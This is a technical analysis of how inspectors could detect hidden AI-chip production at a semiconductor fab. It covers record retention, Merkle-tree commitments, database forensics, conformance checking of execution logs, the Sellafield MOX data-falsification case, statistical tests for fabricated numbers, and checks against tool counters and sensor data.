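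Texas Instruments keeps these records for less time if the chips are for other markets. AI data centre processors are not automotive products, so at a fab with a similar policy, an inspector might find the full history of a 12-year-old car chip but not of a five-year-old AI chip. If the operator relabelled AI chips as phone chips, their records would also expire on the phone chips' schedule.

Customer contracts can also require long retention. Spectrolab's *Production, Quality and Inspection Records Minimum 10 Year Retention Requirement* (2022) requires suppliers to keep inspection and test results for at least 10 years after the final payment, and the results must be traceable to individual lots where applicable. Semiconductor Engineering's article reports retention periods of 10 to 15 years for military and automotive contracts.

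Software vendors give similar ranges. PDF Solutions puts retention at 5 to 15 years, depending on the customer and the application, and yieldWerx's *Data Archive & Purge Module* advertises archiving for 10 to 20 years. These are marketing claims about what customers need, and a particular fab may keep its records for a much shorter time.

Automotive rules do not always require long retention either. Elsmar's *4.1.2 Records Retention*, a copy of an automotive quality rule on an internet forum, requires suppliers to keep control charts and test results only until the end of the calendar year after the one in which they were created. A supplier could therefore discard a result from January 2024 at the end of 2025. Part approvals, tooling records and purchase orders must be kept for as long as the part is active, plus one calendar year. The *Record Retention Policy* (2018) of TI Fluid Systems,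 a car-parts supplier unrelated to Texas Instruments, applies the same longer period.

Customers may have copies of some records that the fab has deleted, but they do not receive everything. Texas Instruments' *General Quality Guidelines Aerospace and Defense Supplement* (2025) states that the company gives customers no copies of its records and does not ask for their approval before destroying them. According to PDF Solutions, foundries typically give chip designers the electrical measurements from test structures on each wafer but keep data on defects and dimensions to themselves. An AI chip designer could therefore have wafer-level evidence after the foundry has discarded its own copy. If the lot was hidden, however, the designer might also be part of the deception.

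### Purchasing and tax records

Purchasing records often outlast technical ones because tax and accounting laws require companies to keep them for minimum periods, which vary widely. US businesses generally need to keep tax records for at least three years, and longer in some circumstances. China's rules on accounting archives, in force since 2016, require companies to keep vouchers and ledgers for 30 years. Chemical invoices from a Chinese fab's early years could therefore still exist long after its sensor data is gone, although a state behind the deception could order changes to them.

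An invoice usually contains a date and a quantity, so old invoices can still show how activity changed from month to month. The link between a delivery and the wafers that used it is easier to lose. Texas Instruments stores suppliers' quality certificates electronically, and its MES tracks which batches of material went into which products. If a fab deletes the MES entries but keeps the invoices, the inspector can still tell how much resist the fab bought, but not which lots used it.

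### What an inspector could rebuild

The table roughly shows what an inspector might find at a fab with Intel's seven-year archive and Texas Instruments' 15-year rule for car chips. It also assumes that the fab deletes raw sensor readings after 90 days and that the archive includes the execution log. Actual fabs will differ.

| Age of production | Records likely to exist | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|
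| One month | Full execution log, raw readings and summaries; recent tool logs | Each wafer at each step, with signals from moment to moment |
| One year | Execution log, summaries, recent test results and maintenance files; few raw readings | Each wafer or lot at each step, with a few statistics per sensor |
| Five years | Archived execution log, invoices, some outside service and packaging records | Each lot at each step if the archive is complete; otherwise monthly totals |
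| Fifteen years | Histories of car-chip lots near the end of their period; annual accounts; invoices in some countries | Individual lots for car chips; monthly or annual totals for most others |

As records age, the inspector loses ways to check them against each other. After one month, the raw sensor readings can help to test a suspicious entry in the execution log. After five years, the archived log may still be as detailed, but most of the sensor data that could contradict it is gone. The inspector then has to check the fab's detailed records against outsiders' totals, which may be too coarse to reveal a 5 percent discrepancy.

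### Routine and suspicious deletion

A written retention policy is the natural place to start, but the inspector needs the version that applied when the records were deleted. Texas Instruments warns that its retention periods can change without notice, and it publishes a dated list of revisions with its guidelines. An old copy held by a customer or an outside auditor would be better evidence than one the operator prints out for the inspection.

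Routine deletion tends to leave regular gaps. If a fab deletes raw readings after 90 days, the oldest surviving readings should have about the same date on every tool with the same settings. Intel applies most of its compression to blocks of data that each cover one work week. If a fab also deletes data in weekly blocks, an expired week would disappear entirely. If the illustrative fab's log were missing nine of its 194 lots in every week, weekly deletion would not explain the gaps.

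Some irregularities have innocent causes. A disk can fail, and a fab may keep car-chip records after deleting the rest. Intel keeps the data of lots that are still active after six months, so a few lots can survive from an otherwise empty period. These exceptions to deletion would not explain why a few lots are missing from an otherwise complete period.

The timing of deletions also matters. An automatic job that has run every night for years leaves a different pattern from an administrator's one-time deletion, and the database or its backup software may have logged both. An inspector should ask for an explanation if the retention period drops from two years to 30 days just after a government begins negotiating an agreement, even if the fab then applies the new rule uniformly. If a company has used a short period from the beginning, the inspector will find no irregular gap and will have to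 decide separately how to treat an operator's claim that the records are lost.

### What to preserve first

A preservation order is an instruction to stop destroying records that an investigation may need. Companies already have procedures for this. TI Fluid Systems (2023), for example, requires staff to keep relevant records while a lawsuit or investigation is active or threatened. An AI agreement would need a similar rule with a definite starting date. Otherwise, an operator could keep deleting records between the first talk of an inspection and the inspectors' arrival.

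The order should first stop the automatic deletion jobs and prevent tools from overwriting their logs. Inspectors should then copy the local logs and message queues and photograph the counters, because these records have the shortest lives. They should start with the lithography tools, because each service visit may erase another counter total. Production can continue if technicians record each counter's value before they reset it. *Spooled message sending*, a page from a controller manual, describes a system that stores queued messages on a memory card, so inspectors should also secure any removable storage before anyone replaces it.

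Keeping every raw reading would take another 1.3 terabytes a day at the rate estimated above, and an operator may object that the available disks would soon fill. The inspector could accept summaries for most tools but require the fab to keep all readings from the 15 lithography tools, which produce only about 11 terabytes a year. If the fab sells a tool, it should leave the disks in the tool or hand them to the inspectors before the sale.

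The large databases come next. Copying 800 terabytes at 10 gigabits a second takes just over a week, which is another reason to stop the deletion jobs before copying begins. Inspectors should also copy old backups, offline archives and the logs of past deletions, and give priority to scrap and rework records because these help explain an innocent surplus. They can also publish a hash commitment, a short fingerprint of the copied data that can be used to detect any later change.

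Toolmakers, chemical suppliers and packaging firms need their own preservation requests on the same day. Their records may be safer from the operator, but each company also deletes records on a schedule and will keep doing so until somebody tells it about the investigation.

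## Examining the execution log itself for signs of later editing

An inspector can start testing the execution log before outside companies answer requests for records. The most decisive test is to compare the log with older copies. After that, the inspector can look for traces of editing in the database, events that could not have happened in a working fab, and numbers that seem copied or made up. A careful forger can pass these later tests more easily because they check the log against rules the forger also knows.

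### Older copies

The inspector restores an old backup of the log on a separate computer and compares its entries with the current log by lot number and process step. Some differences are normal because engineers correct mistakes and split lots, but they usually do this within days, while the lot is still in the fab. If a lot appears in a backup made two months after the lot was finished but not in the current log, an ordinary correction is an unlikely explanation.

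Even a fragment of the old log can be enough. Suppose an auditor once picked lots at random from the illustrative fab's true log and wrote down their numbers. That log contained 10,080 lots, and the operator later deleted 480 of them, or 4.8 percent. The chance that a sample of n lots includes at least one deleted lot is:

1 − (1 − 480/10,080)ⁿ

For 62 lots, this comes to 95 percent, so the auditor's old working papers would probably expose the deletion. Reports to customers are less useful because each one normally lists only that customer's lots, so a phone maker's report would not have included the hidden AI chips.

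### Hashes and Merkle trees

A company can make later changes to its log detectable without giving anyone a copy. It runs the log through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one digit produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If the company publishes the hash, anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

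A single hash has the drawback that an inspector needs the whole file to check any part of it. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing the entries in pairs. Take a log with four entries:

- Entry 1: lot 101, 25 wafers
- Entry 2: lot 102, 25 wafers
- Entry 3: lot 103, 24 wafers
- Entry 4: lot 104, 25 wafers

The company hashes each entry to get H1, H2, H3 and H4. It joins H1 to H2 and hashes the result to get H12, and does the same with H3 and H4 to get H34. It then joins H12 to H34 and hashes the result to get the root, which is the only value it publishes.

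To prove that entry 3 was in the log, the company gives the inspector the entry along with H4 and H12. The inspector hashes the entry to get H3, combines it with H4 to get H34, and combines that with H12. If the result equals the published root, the entry is unchanged. The inspector learns nothing about lots 101 and 102, and could learn about lot 104 only by guessing its entry and checking the guess against H4. The company can prevent this by adding a random number to each entry before hashing it.

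Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. The illustrative fab's declared production creates about 9.6 million entries a year, so 24 hashes would be enough to check any one of them.

Proofs for single entries do not reveal deletions, because the operator can choose which entries to prove. To detect a deletion, the inspector has to obtain the complete list and recompute the root. An operator that has removed entry 3 cannot reproduce the published root from the other three. Honest corrections would also change the root, so a fab that uses this method should record a correction as a new entry and leave the old one in place.

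In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, the blogger nacicankaya proposes that TSMC do this for its record of chip identifiers. Modern processors each carry a unique number, which the fab burns into tiny fuses on the die during wafer testing. It typically encodes the lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer. An inspector can read the number through test pins on the circuit board without opening the chip's package. Blown fuses cannot be restored, so an attacker could damage a number but could not freely choose a new one without rebuilding the circuitry.

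Under the proposal, TSMC would publish a new root each time it added a batch of identifiers, but would keep the identifiers and the size of the batch private. nacicankaya compares this to Certificate Transparency, a public system that uses Merkle trees to log websites' security certificates. The proposal assumes that TSMC has kept a suitable archive. This is likely, given how chipmakers trace defects, but nacicankaya infers it without citing confirmation from the company.

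The main reason for urgency is that insiders might alter the archive. nacicankaya cites the August 2025 detention of three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing process secrets. Photographing a screen is much easier than changing a production database, so the case is only weak evidence that insiders could alter the archive. A stronger argument for acting early is that a hash TSMC publishes before any dispute will be more credible than one it publishes under political pressure.

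With such a record, an inspector counting chips in a data centre would need to find only one whose identifier is missing from the committed list to contradict the list. The inspector would still have to find that chip, and an operator that hides 480 lots would probably also hide the computers that use them.

Like any stored fingerprint, a root gives no protection if the operator left the hidden lots out of the log before hashing it. nacicankaya calls this scenario somewhat contrived, because someone would have had to hide chips before governments had much reason to want secret production. That judgment is reasonable for TSMC's past output, but less so for Chinese fabs, which have had a motive since the US export controls of 2022. A root published today also can't reveal an edit made last year.

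### Traces in the database

If no older copy or commitment exists, the database may still contain evidence of an edit. The checks below are based on how database software generally works, and their results depend on the product and its settings. Inspectors should run them on a complete copy of the disks, because an export of the log omits most of this evidence.

Databases commonly write each change to a transaction log before applying it to the stored data, so that they can recover after a crash. This log is separate from the fab's execution log and would record the removal of the 480 lots. Many systems reuse the transaction log's space within days, but the backup system may have archived older logs. Deleted rows can also remain on the disk for a while, because a database often marks their space as free and overwrites it only when it needs the room.

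Gaps in serial numbers can reveal a deletion long after those traces are gone. If the database numbered every entry in the illustrative fab's true log, the deletion would leave 480,000 of about 10 million numbers missing, or roughly 1,300 a day. Most of the missing numbers would be isolated, because the database was also numbering entries for other lots at the same time.

Gaps in the entry numbers also have innocent causes. Some databases reserve numbers in blocks and lose the unused ones when they restart, which creates a run of missing numbers at a known time. A failed transaction can use up a single number without leaving an entry, which looks more like a deletion. The inspector needs to know how often gaps normally occur, perhaps from a table that nobody had a reason to edit. The operator could renumber the remaining entries to close the gaps, but would then have to correct every measurement,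 rework and scrap record that refers to an old number.

Added entries leave different traces. Suppose the operator inserts false repair records in 2026 to explain idle tools in 2023. If the database stores rows in order of arrival, the false rows may sit among genuine rows from 2026. This trace will not appear in databases that sort rows by date, and reorganising a table can erase it. The operator might set the server's clock back before adding the entries, but the transaction log usually numbers its records independently of the clock. The inspector would then find times that jump backwards while the sequence numbers continue to rise.

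An entry can also refer to something that did not exist on its stated date. Many systems store the recipe revision, user account or software version with each step. If a repair is dated March 2023 but the account that entered it was created in 2025, the entry is false, or at least somebody changed it later. Software upgrades sometimes rewrite old entries in a new format, so the inspector should check whether the same anachronism appears throughout the table or only in a few suspicious rows.

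A careful administrator can avoid nearly all of these traces by exporting the log, editing the export and loading it into a new database in date order. The new database will look clean, but the operator has to explain why it exists, and the old system's last backup may contradict it.

### Events that could not have happened

A log that looks untouched can still record events that could not have happened. The simplest check is to compare wafer counts between steps. If 25 wafers leave one tool and 23 enter the next, the log should contain an entry for two scrapped wafers or for a split lot.

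The same check works for the whole fab. If wafers take three months to go through the illustrative fab, the altered log implies that the fab held about 60,000 unfinished wafers on a typical day, when it actually held about 63,000. An old stock count would therefore exceed the log's figure by about 3,000 wafers, even though every lot left in the log has a consistent history.

Tools also have physical limits. At 200 wafers an hour, a lithography tool needs 7.5 minutes for a lot of 25, so an entry that lasts three minutes is wrong. A tool that handles one lot at a time cannot have two in progress, but some furnaces heat several lots together, and a lithography tool may take in the first wafers of one lot while it finishes the last wafers of another. The inspector also has to allow time for the rail system to move a carrier between tools. Some steps have a maximum waiting time because a cleaned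 wafer surface deteriorates if it stands too long.

Deleting an entire lot breaks none of these rules, but it leaves a gap of about 7.5 minutes at each of the lot's 70 lithography visits. Deleting 480 lots a year would leave 33,600 gaps, or about six a day on each of the 15 tools. Most would look normal, because a tool often stands idle when no lot is ready. A gap is suspicious if the log shows other lots waiting for the same tool, since the MES would usually have sent one of them in. An unaltered log will also contain some of these gaps, for example when a photomask is missing, but it should not contain an unusual number that are exactly as long as one lot takes.

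Inspectors can check the order of the steps using conformance checking, which compares each recorded sequence with a model of the permitted ones. The method comes from process mining, a field that reconstructs how organisations work from their event logs. For example, the permitted route for one layer might be coat, expose, develop, measure, etch. If the measurement fails, staff strip off the resist and start again at coat. The table applies this model to four hypothetical lots.

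| Lot | Steps in the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 201 | Coat, expose, develop, measure, etch | Fits |
| 202 | Coat, expose, develop, measure, strip, coat, expose, develop, measure, etch | Fits, with one round of rework |
| 203 | Coat, develop, measure, etch | No exposure |
| 204 | Coat, expose, develop, measure, strip, etch | Etching without a new pattern |

Software finds the smallest number of additions and removals that would make each sequence fit. Lot 203 needs one addition, and lot 204 needs one removal. A common score, called fitness, is:

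fitness = 1 − edits needed ÷ (steps in the log + steps in the shortest permitted route)

Lots 201 and 202 score 1, lot 203 scores 1 − 1/9, or 0.89, and lot 204 scores 1 − 1/11, or 0.91. The score helps the inspector rank thousands of lots, but the particular violation matters more. Lot 203 could not have been patterned without an exposure, so its log is incomplete or false. Lot 204 may have gone through a second round of lithography that is missing from the log, or someone may have entered the strip step by mistake.

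The model should come from the fab's route documents, preferably an old version that a customer or auditor has kept. Software can also derive a model from the log, but if the log has been systematically falsified, the model will include the false patterns as normal.

Conformance checking is most useful against relabelling. If the operator relabels 480 lots of AI chips as phone chips but changes nothing else, each lot will still have 70 lithography passes, while the phone chip's route has 60. The extra passes could be mistaken for rework in the fab-wide total, but real rework would be scattered over many lots and layers, whereas the relabelled lots would all have the same ten extra passes in the same places. To hide this pattern, the operator also has to rewrite the lots' step histories.

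### Copied measurements at Sellafield

An operator can delete a wafer lot without making up any numbers, but it needs numbers to add a false record, such as an experimental run, a repair or a set of poor test results that lowers the reported yield. The easiest way to get them is to copy genuine numbers from elsewhere. A case at a nuclear fuel plant in Britain shows how such copying can be discovered.

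In the 1990s, the state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL) made mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of uranium and plutonium oxides, at a small plant at Sellafield. POST's *Mixed Oxide Nuclear Fuel (MOX)*, a parliamentary briefing from April 2000, describes how the plant checked its fuel pellets. A laser device measured the diameter of every pellet at three points, and the plant rejected any that were the wrong size. At customers' request, workers then measured about 5 percent of the accepted pellets again by hand and typed the results into a spreadsheet. For a typical lot, they measured 200 pellets and entered about 600 numbers.

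Some workers skipped the hand measurements and copied the numbers from earlier spreadsheets. Thorne (2012), in *The misuse of spreadsheets in the nuclear fuel industry*, adds that they changed the lot and batch numbers so that each copy looked genuine. On 20 August 1999, a member of the quality control team noticed similarities between the data for successive lots. A worker admitted the falsification two weeks later. BNFL reported it to the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the British safety regulator, on 10 September, the same day the *Independent* newspaper told the company it was planning an article.

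Connor (1999) reported in *Now Sellafield admits to 22 faked nuclear safety checks* that BNFL first counted 11 affected lots and then 22. These were among 193 lots for the Japanese utility Kansai Electric that had not yet left Sellafield. BNFL said categorically that an earlier shipment, which was about to reach Japan, contained no fuel with falsified data.

Eight days later, Boggan (1999) reported contrary evidence in *BNFL in new row over plutonium shipment*. Hidiyuki Koyama, a professor at Osaka Prefectural University, had examined the shipment's data for anti-nuclear campaigners. In lot P824, 68 of the 200 pellets had exactly the same measurements as the same-numbered pellets in the previous lot.

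Whether 68 matches are suspicious depends on how often unrelated pellets match. If two random pellets have the same recorded measurements 10 percent of the time, chance should produce about 20 matches in 200, and 68 would be practically impossible. But 68 would be unremarkable if the pellets are so uniform that the rate is 30 percent, since chance should then produce about 60. The newspaper article does not give the rate, so the count alone does not show whether the matches are suspicious.

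BNFL made a similar argument about other lots. In December, the company acknowledged to the environmental news site edie that the data sheets for three delivered lots had too many similarities. Its spokesman denied falsification, arguing that the duplicates were much less frequent than in the proven cases. According to POST, the inspectorate had told Japanese officials by 16 December that four of the eight delivered fuel assemblies were implicated. The World Socialist Web Site's *Safety breaches disrupt privatisation of British Nuclear Fuels* (2000), a partisan account, states that the inspectorate's final report put the total at 31 affected lots.

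The inspectorate published that report in February 2000. It found that four of the plant's five shifts were involved to varying extents. In conclusions that Nuclear Engineering International reprinted, the inspectorate blamed management failure and said the tedium of the job and the easily manipulated computer system contributed, but it could not establish a motive. It judged the fuel safe because the laser had already measured every pellet.

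Green Action, a campaign group that opposed MOX fuel altogether, objected that the inspectorate had missed part of the falsification. Its *Critique of NII Report on British Nuclear Fuels MOX Fuel Quality Control* (2000) quotes the inspectorate's own admission that its statistical analysis did not detect the copying in lot P814. Someone had copied a large block from one spreadsheet to a different position in another, which the analysis was not designed to find. The inspectorate maintained that this did not invalidate its conclusions.

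An inspector can avoid the same mistake by comparing two lots at every offset. The software first compares pellet 1 in one lot with pellet 1 in the other, then shifts one list so that pellet 1 lines up with pellet 2, and so on. Unrelated lots should match at roughly the same rate at every offset. If a block was copied, the match rate spikes at one offset, and the other offsets show the normal rate, which was missing from the count for lot P824.

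The campaigners also attacked the conclusion that the fuel was safe. Greenpeace's *Eight key issues which the NII report on Japanese MOX fuel* (2000) lists seven lots that passed the laser check and then failed the hand check. Green Action adds that the laser took all three readings near the middle of the pellet instead of along its length. This weakens the inspectorate's claim that the laser check was sufficient on its own, but it does not show that the pellets with copied data were the wrong size.

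Kansai Electric instead compared the diameters of the hand-measured pellets with the laser readings for all the pellets in the lot. The hand-measured pellets were supposed to be a random sample, so the two distributions should have been about the same. Green Action reports that Kansai picked out 16 lots with especially large differences. In some, the sample's diameters were more spread out than the full lot's, and in others they had peaks that the full lot lacked. The inspectorate replied that the two checks could give different results for several reasons. A fab inspector could make the same comparison wherever a fab measures a few wafers by one method and all of them by another, but would first need to learn how much the methods normally disagree.

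Copied data can also replace records that were lost by accident. According to a minister's written answer in Hansard (2000), the record of the British parliament, staff in 1996 accidentally deleted the measurements for a lot of German fuel that had already passed, and filled the gap with data from an earlier lot. The copied numbers were false, but they did not conceal a failed check. An inspector who finds a duplicated block in a fab's log can be confident that it is not a genuine record of both lots, but will not yet know what it replaced.

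Kansai, the customer, could have found the problem sooner. The Japan Times' *MOX OK with Kepco scandal or no* (2000) reports that Kansai admitted it had trusted BNFL too much and made no rigorous independent check. Koyama, who had only the released data, raised doubts about the shipment more than two months before Kansai suspended its plans to use the fuel.

The Sellafield workers were avoiding a boring task and made little effort to disguise the copies. A fab operator hiding AI chips would probably be more careful, but it would also have to falsify far more numbers. Software can search the illustrative fab's whole log for repeated sequences of processing times. If two unrelated processing times have a 10 percent chance of matching, the chance that 20 in a row match is 1 in 10²⁰. The log's 9.6 million entries contain about 46 trillion pairs of starting points, so searching a million such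 logs should produce fewer than one accidental match on average. Real processing times are not independent, so the inspector would have to look for longer sequences on tools with very regular timing.

### Numbers that people make up

People who invent numbers tend to leave patterns in them. Pitt and Hill (2013), in *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Numerical Data*, examined the notebooks of a research specialist in a radiation biology laboratory whose experiments involved counting cell colonies in three dishes and using the average. Someone who wants a particular average can write it down as one of the three counts, then add and subtract about the same amount to get the other two, so invented sets of three should contain their own average unusually often.

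In the specialist's data, 690 of 1,343 sets (51 percent) contained their rounded average, compared with 109 of 572 (19 percent) for other members of the laboratory. Pitt and Hill then calculated how often this would happen by chance, treating the three counts in each set as independent random numbers from the same Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of this type. Under that model, the chance that a set contains its rounded average is at most 42 percent, whatever the true average. Even at that rate, the probability of 690 or more such sets is less than three in a trillion.

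Fabs often measure one wafer at several points, so an operator who invents readings to fit a desired average could leave a similar pattern. But the 42 percent limit applies only to counts, so for line widths or film thicknesses the inspector would need a new model or genuine measurements from the same tool.

The specialist's counts also had an uneven distribution of last digits and too many numbers that ended in a pair of equal digits. When the last digit has no practical importance, each digit from 0 to 9 should often appear about equally. A chi-square test measures the departure from this:

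χ² = sum of (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

Suppose an inspector collects the lengths of 1,000 repairs in minutes and expects each last digit to appear 100 times. If 0 and 5 each appear 150 times and the other eight digits split the remaining 700 equally, the chi-square statistic is 62.5. Chance alone would produce a value above 16.9 only 5 percent of the time. But a technician who enters repair times by hand may round them to the nearest five minutes, so honest records could give the same result. Times the tool reports automatically should not show this rounding unless its software introduces it.

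Too little variation is another warning sign. Pitt and Hill describe how Uri Simonsohn uncovered fabricated psychology papers after noticing that their averages varied considerably but their standard deviations were remarkably similar. In a fab, invented processing times might cluster too closely around the target, without the occasional delays of real tools.

Each of these tests needs genuine data for comparison. Pitt and Hill had notebooks from nine colleagues who used the same or similar methods, and data from three outside laboratories. An inspector at a fab could compare suspicious entries with those from another tool of the same model, or from a period before the operator had a motive to lie. The inspector should also choose the tests in advance, because if 1,000 tests each have a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, about ten will flag an honest log.

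### Logs written by a simulator

An operator more skilled than the Sellafield workers would use software to generate the false entries. Fabs already plan production with simulators that apply the same rules the inspector checks. A simulated lot can follow the permitted route, queue at each tool and take a plausible time at every step. The software can draw its numbers from the fab's genuine records, so their last digits and variation will look right. AI models trained on those records could also imitate patterns that nobody has written down as rules.

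Such forgeries can still contain detectable errors. A model trained on the genuine log may reproduce stretches of it, which a search for duplicates could find. Simulators may also miss events that affect many lots at once. If a lithography tool's light source weakens for a week, every lot on that tool takes slightly longer. False lots with independently generated times would not show this slowdown. But the operator can run the same tests before the inspector arrives and regenerate the entries until they pass.

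The operator would find it harder to hide the 33,600 holes left by the deleted lots. A simulator could fill them by moving waiting lots into the empty times, as the MES would have done if the hidden lots had never existed. The moved lots would then reach their next tools earlier, which would change the order there too. The operator would therefore have to alter the times of many genuine entries to hide the deletions. Each altered time could contradict an old backup, a packaging firm's receipt or a tool's own record of when it processed the wafers.

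## Comparing the log with tool counters and sensor data

A forger who controls the MES can make the execution log internally consistent, but the tools also have counters. An inspector can take the change in a counter between two dates and check whether the log accounts for it. The arithmetic is simple, but it is much harder to establish how much of any surplus over the log came from honest rework and testing.

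### What the tools count

Most counters are there for maintenance, so they measure whatever wears a part out. SEMI's reliability standard, E10, originally measured equipment by time and cycles. Sun's *Standard for Definition and Measurement of Equipment Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM)* describes a March 2021 revision that added other measures of work, such as pulse counts for lithography lasers and operating hours for the radio-frequency (RF) generators that power plasma tools.

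The table shows what an inspector should generally expect, though each toolmaker decides the details.

| Counter | What raises it besides product wafers | What happens at maintenance |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers processed | Rework, test wafers | The service total goes back to zero; a lifetime total usually continues |
| Laser pulses | Rework, test wafers, calibration | The count for a worn part restarts; the light source's own total usually continues |
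| Plasma hours | Test wafers, cleaning cycles with no wafer inside | Often restarts when technicians replace chamber parts |
| Pump hours | Idle time, because pumps usually keep running | Moves with the pump if technicians swap it |
| Robot moves | Any wafer transfer, including practice cycles | Restarts with a new robot |

The tool's main controller normally stores the wafer count. Light sources, RF generators and pumps often have their own controllers, so one tool can store counts in several places. Technicians can reset the service totals, but changing a lifetime total may require the toolmaker's access codes. The manuals describing these permissions are rarely public.

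*Semiconductor Fab recovers more than 1,400 hours of process tool time*, a case study by the equipment maker Edwards, describes a fab that scheduled maintenance of its vacuum equipment by age and run time alone. Pump hours are a poor measure of production because a pump runs whether or not a wafer is in the chamber, but they can still contradict a log that shows a tool switched off for a month.

A count of robot moves is easier to convert into a wafer count. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Using Predictive Maintenance To Boost IC Manufacturing Efficiency*, Patrick Pannese of PDF Solutions describes a vacuum robot that makes 86,000 moves a day and a tool that processes 300 wafers an hour. If both figures apply to one tool running around the clock, the robot makes about 12 moves per wafer.

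### The counter equation

For a wafer counter, the comparison between two dates is:

counter change = logged production passes + rework passes + test and conditioning passes + discrepancy

Conditioning wafers are blanks that staff run through a tool to bring it to a steady state before production. The first term leaves out rework because the MES logs rework as extra entries, so the inspector would otherwise count it twice. A positive discrepancy means the tools did more work than the operator accounted for. A negative one means the log contains passes that these tools never made, which could happen if the operator invented lots or credited the fab with another site's work.

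The illustrative fab's log implies 16.8 million lithography passes a year. Suppose the inspector has good evidence that rework and test wafers add 3 percent, or 504,000 passes, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the error) of 1 percentage point, or 168,000 passes. The counters on the 15 lithography tools advanced by 18,144,000 over the year, ignoring any rework on the hidden wafers. So:

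18,144,000 − 16,800,000 − 504,000 = 840,000 unexplained passes

840,000 ÷ 168,000 = 5 standard deviations

If errors in the allowance follow a normal distribution, an honest fab would show a surplus this large about once in 3.5 million cases. That probability is less reliable than it looks, because an error in the allowance is more likely to come from a wrong assumption than from random variation. Still, the inspector would have strong grounds to ask where the passes came from.

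The operator can explain the hidden passes without disputing any counter reading. It only has to persuade the inspector that rework and testing add 8 percent. The allowance is then 1,344,000 passes, equal to the sum of the 504,000 legitimate passes and the 840,000 hidden ones, which leaves no discrepancy.

Making the allowance uncertain would help the operator almost as much. If the inspector can estimate it only as 3 percent, plus or minus 3 percentage points, the standard deviation rises to 504,000 passes. The gap is then 1.7 standard deviations, and about one honest fab in 20 would show a larger gap by chance. Better counters would not help, because all the uncertainty is in the allowance. The inspector therefore needs separate evidence for the allowance, preferably from outside the log.

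### Evidence for the allowance

A fab's rework figure usually comes from its manufacturing execution system (MES). FabTime (2021), a company that sells fab management software, says in its newsletter that each transaction in its system has a yes/no flag for rework. A standard chart groups the wafer moves not flagged as rework by lot owner, such as production, engineering or test. An operator that can edit the log can also edit these flags and owners, so a chart showing 8 percent rework is no more trustworthy than the log it is based on.

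The details of the rework entries are harder to fake than the percentage. According to FabTime, when some of a lot's wafers fail inspection, staff generally split them into a "child" lot and send it back through the steps, while the rest of the lot waits or goes ahead. If a typical child lot has six wafers, the operator needs 140,000 false child lots a year to explain 840,000 passes, or more than 380 a day. Each needs a parent lot, a failed measurement and a step that strips off the resist. Full lots of 25 sent back for rework without a parent would look odd.

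Checking whether the fab was slow enough for so much rework is less useful. Rework lengthens queues. In FabTime's example, two hours of rework a day on one busy tool raise the average time at that tool from 2.67 to 4 times the processing time. The hidden wafers in the illustrative fab also occupied its tools, so the queues would be about as long whether the extra tool time went to rework or to hidden wafers.

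Counters on other kinds of tools provide a better test. *An integrated dispatching rule with on‐line rework consideration in wafer fabrication* (2009), a paper on scheduling, states that fabs allow rework only in the photolithography area. FabTime says the repeated steps are "usually" photolithography. Hidden wafers also have to go through etching, deposition and all the other steps. If test wafers add 1 percent to the passes on the etch tools, an honest fab with heavy lithography rework would have a 1 percent surplus there. The illustrative fab would have a 6 percent surplus, and lithography rework would explain almost none of it.

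The operator might then attribute the surplus to test wafers, which fabs have not always tracked carefully. Semiconductor Digest's *ISMI targets non-product wafer reduction* (2008) describes how an industry consortium, the International SEMATECH Manufacturing Initiative, tried to help fabs use fewer wafers that never become products. At the time, staff handled these wafers "manually with only minimal tracking", although modern fabs tracked each product wafer closely. The article recommended giving every test wafer a permanent identity and tracking it in the same software as product wafers, so newer test wafer records may be better.

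Purchases of test wafers don't reliably show how many tests a fab ran either. Semiconductor Digest explains that fabs clean used test wafers internally or send them to outside firms for reclaiming, and then use them again. A fab that buys few test wafers could still have run many tests.

Physical scale is a more useful guide. To account for 840,000 passes, each of the 15 lithography tools would have to process about 153 extra test wafers a day, or about six full carriers. The inspector can compare this figure with the fab's written tool-check schedule and the toolmaker's recommendations. An operator that claims six carriers a day should be able to say what the tests were for and produce the measurements, since a test wafer is of little use unless someone looks at the result.

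An allowance measured during the inspection may not apply to earlier years. FabTime reports that during the 2021 chip shortage, Jose Garcia of the chipmaker Maxim Integrated said engineers find better ways to do things when supply is short, such as running fewer qualification tests. A fab could therefore have tested much less in 2021 than in 2026. The operator could also run extra tests while the inspectors are watching, to make a high allowance look normal. It would have a harder time influencing figures from other fabs with the same tools and similar products, though fabs differ enough that the inspector should expect a wide range.

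### When a tool was running

A counter total shows how much work a tool did over a period, but trace data can show when it did that work, to the minute. Suppose the log shows a plasma etch tool idle between 14:00 and 15:00, but its trace data for that hour shows gas entering the chamber, the pressure settling, and the RF power rising to 1,500 watts for 60 seconds before falling. This sequence occurs 25 times, with short pauses in which the robot could have changed the wafer. The tool was plainly running, and the 25 cycles match the number of wafers in a full production lot.

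The inspector still has to rule out a conditioning run or a cleaning cycle. The recipe may help, because staff often condition a chamber with a simpler sequence than they use on products. Some tools can also confirm each wafer's identity before processing it, a feature that Cimetrix says was added later to the E90 tracking standard. If the archive includes those confirmations, the inspector can look up the wafers in the log.

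In Semiconductor Engineering's *New Frontiers In Fault Detection And Classification*, Jonathan Holt of PDF Solutions recalls that the trace data for 30,000 wafers at TSMC came to 100 terabytes. At that rate, about 3.3 gigabytes per wafer, the operator of the illustrative fab would have to replace about 40 terabytes of data to hide 12,000 wafers. Engineers use these traces to compare tools that run the same process. An inspector can make the same comparison to look for invented traces, which might lack the small peculiarities of the tools they supposedly came from.

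Deleting the hidden wafers' traces is easier than replacing them, but the operator has to find them all. In the article on predictive maintenance, Mike McIntyre of the inspection company Onto Innovation points out that a newly added sensor records only a signal and a time, so the context has to come from the tool or the MES. This can help an inspector, because an operator who searches for the 480 hidden lot numbers will not find readings that never had a lot number. For example, a flow sensor in an exhaust pipe could still show activity at 14:20 on a day when the log shows every connected tool idle.

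Two sensors that measure different physical quantities can also check each other. The etch tool's RF meter measures electrical power, and thermometers in its cooling circuit measure heat. If all 1,500 watts end up in cooling water that flows at 10 litres a minute, the water leaves about 2.15°C warmer than it entered:

temperature rise = power ÷ (mass of water per second × specific heat)

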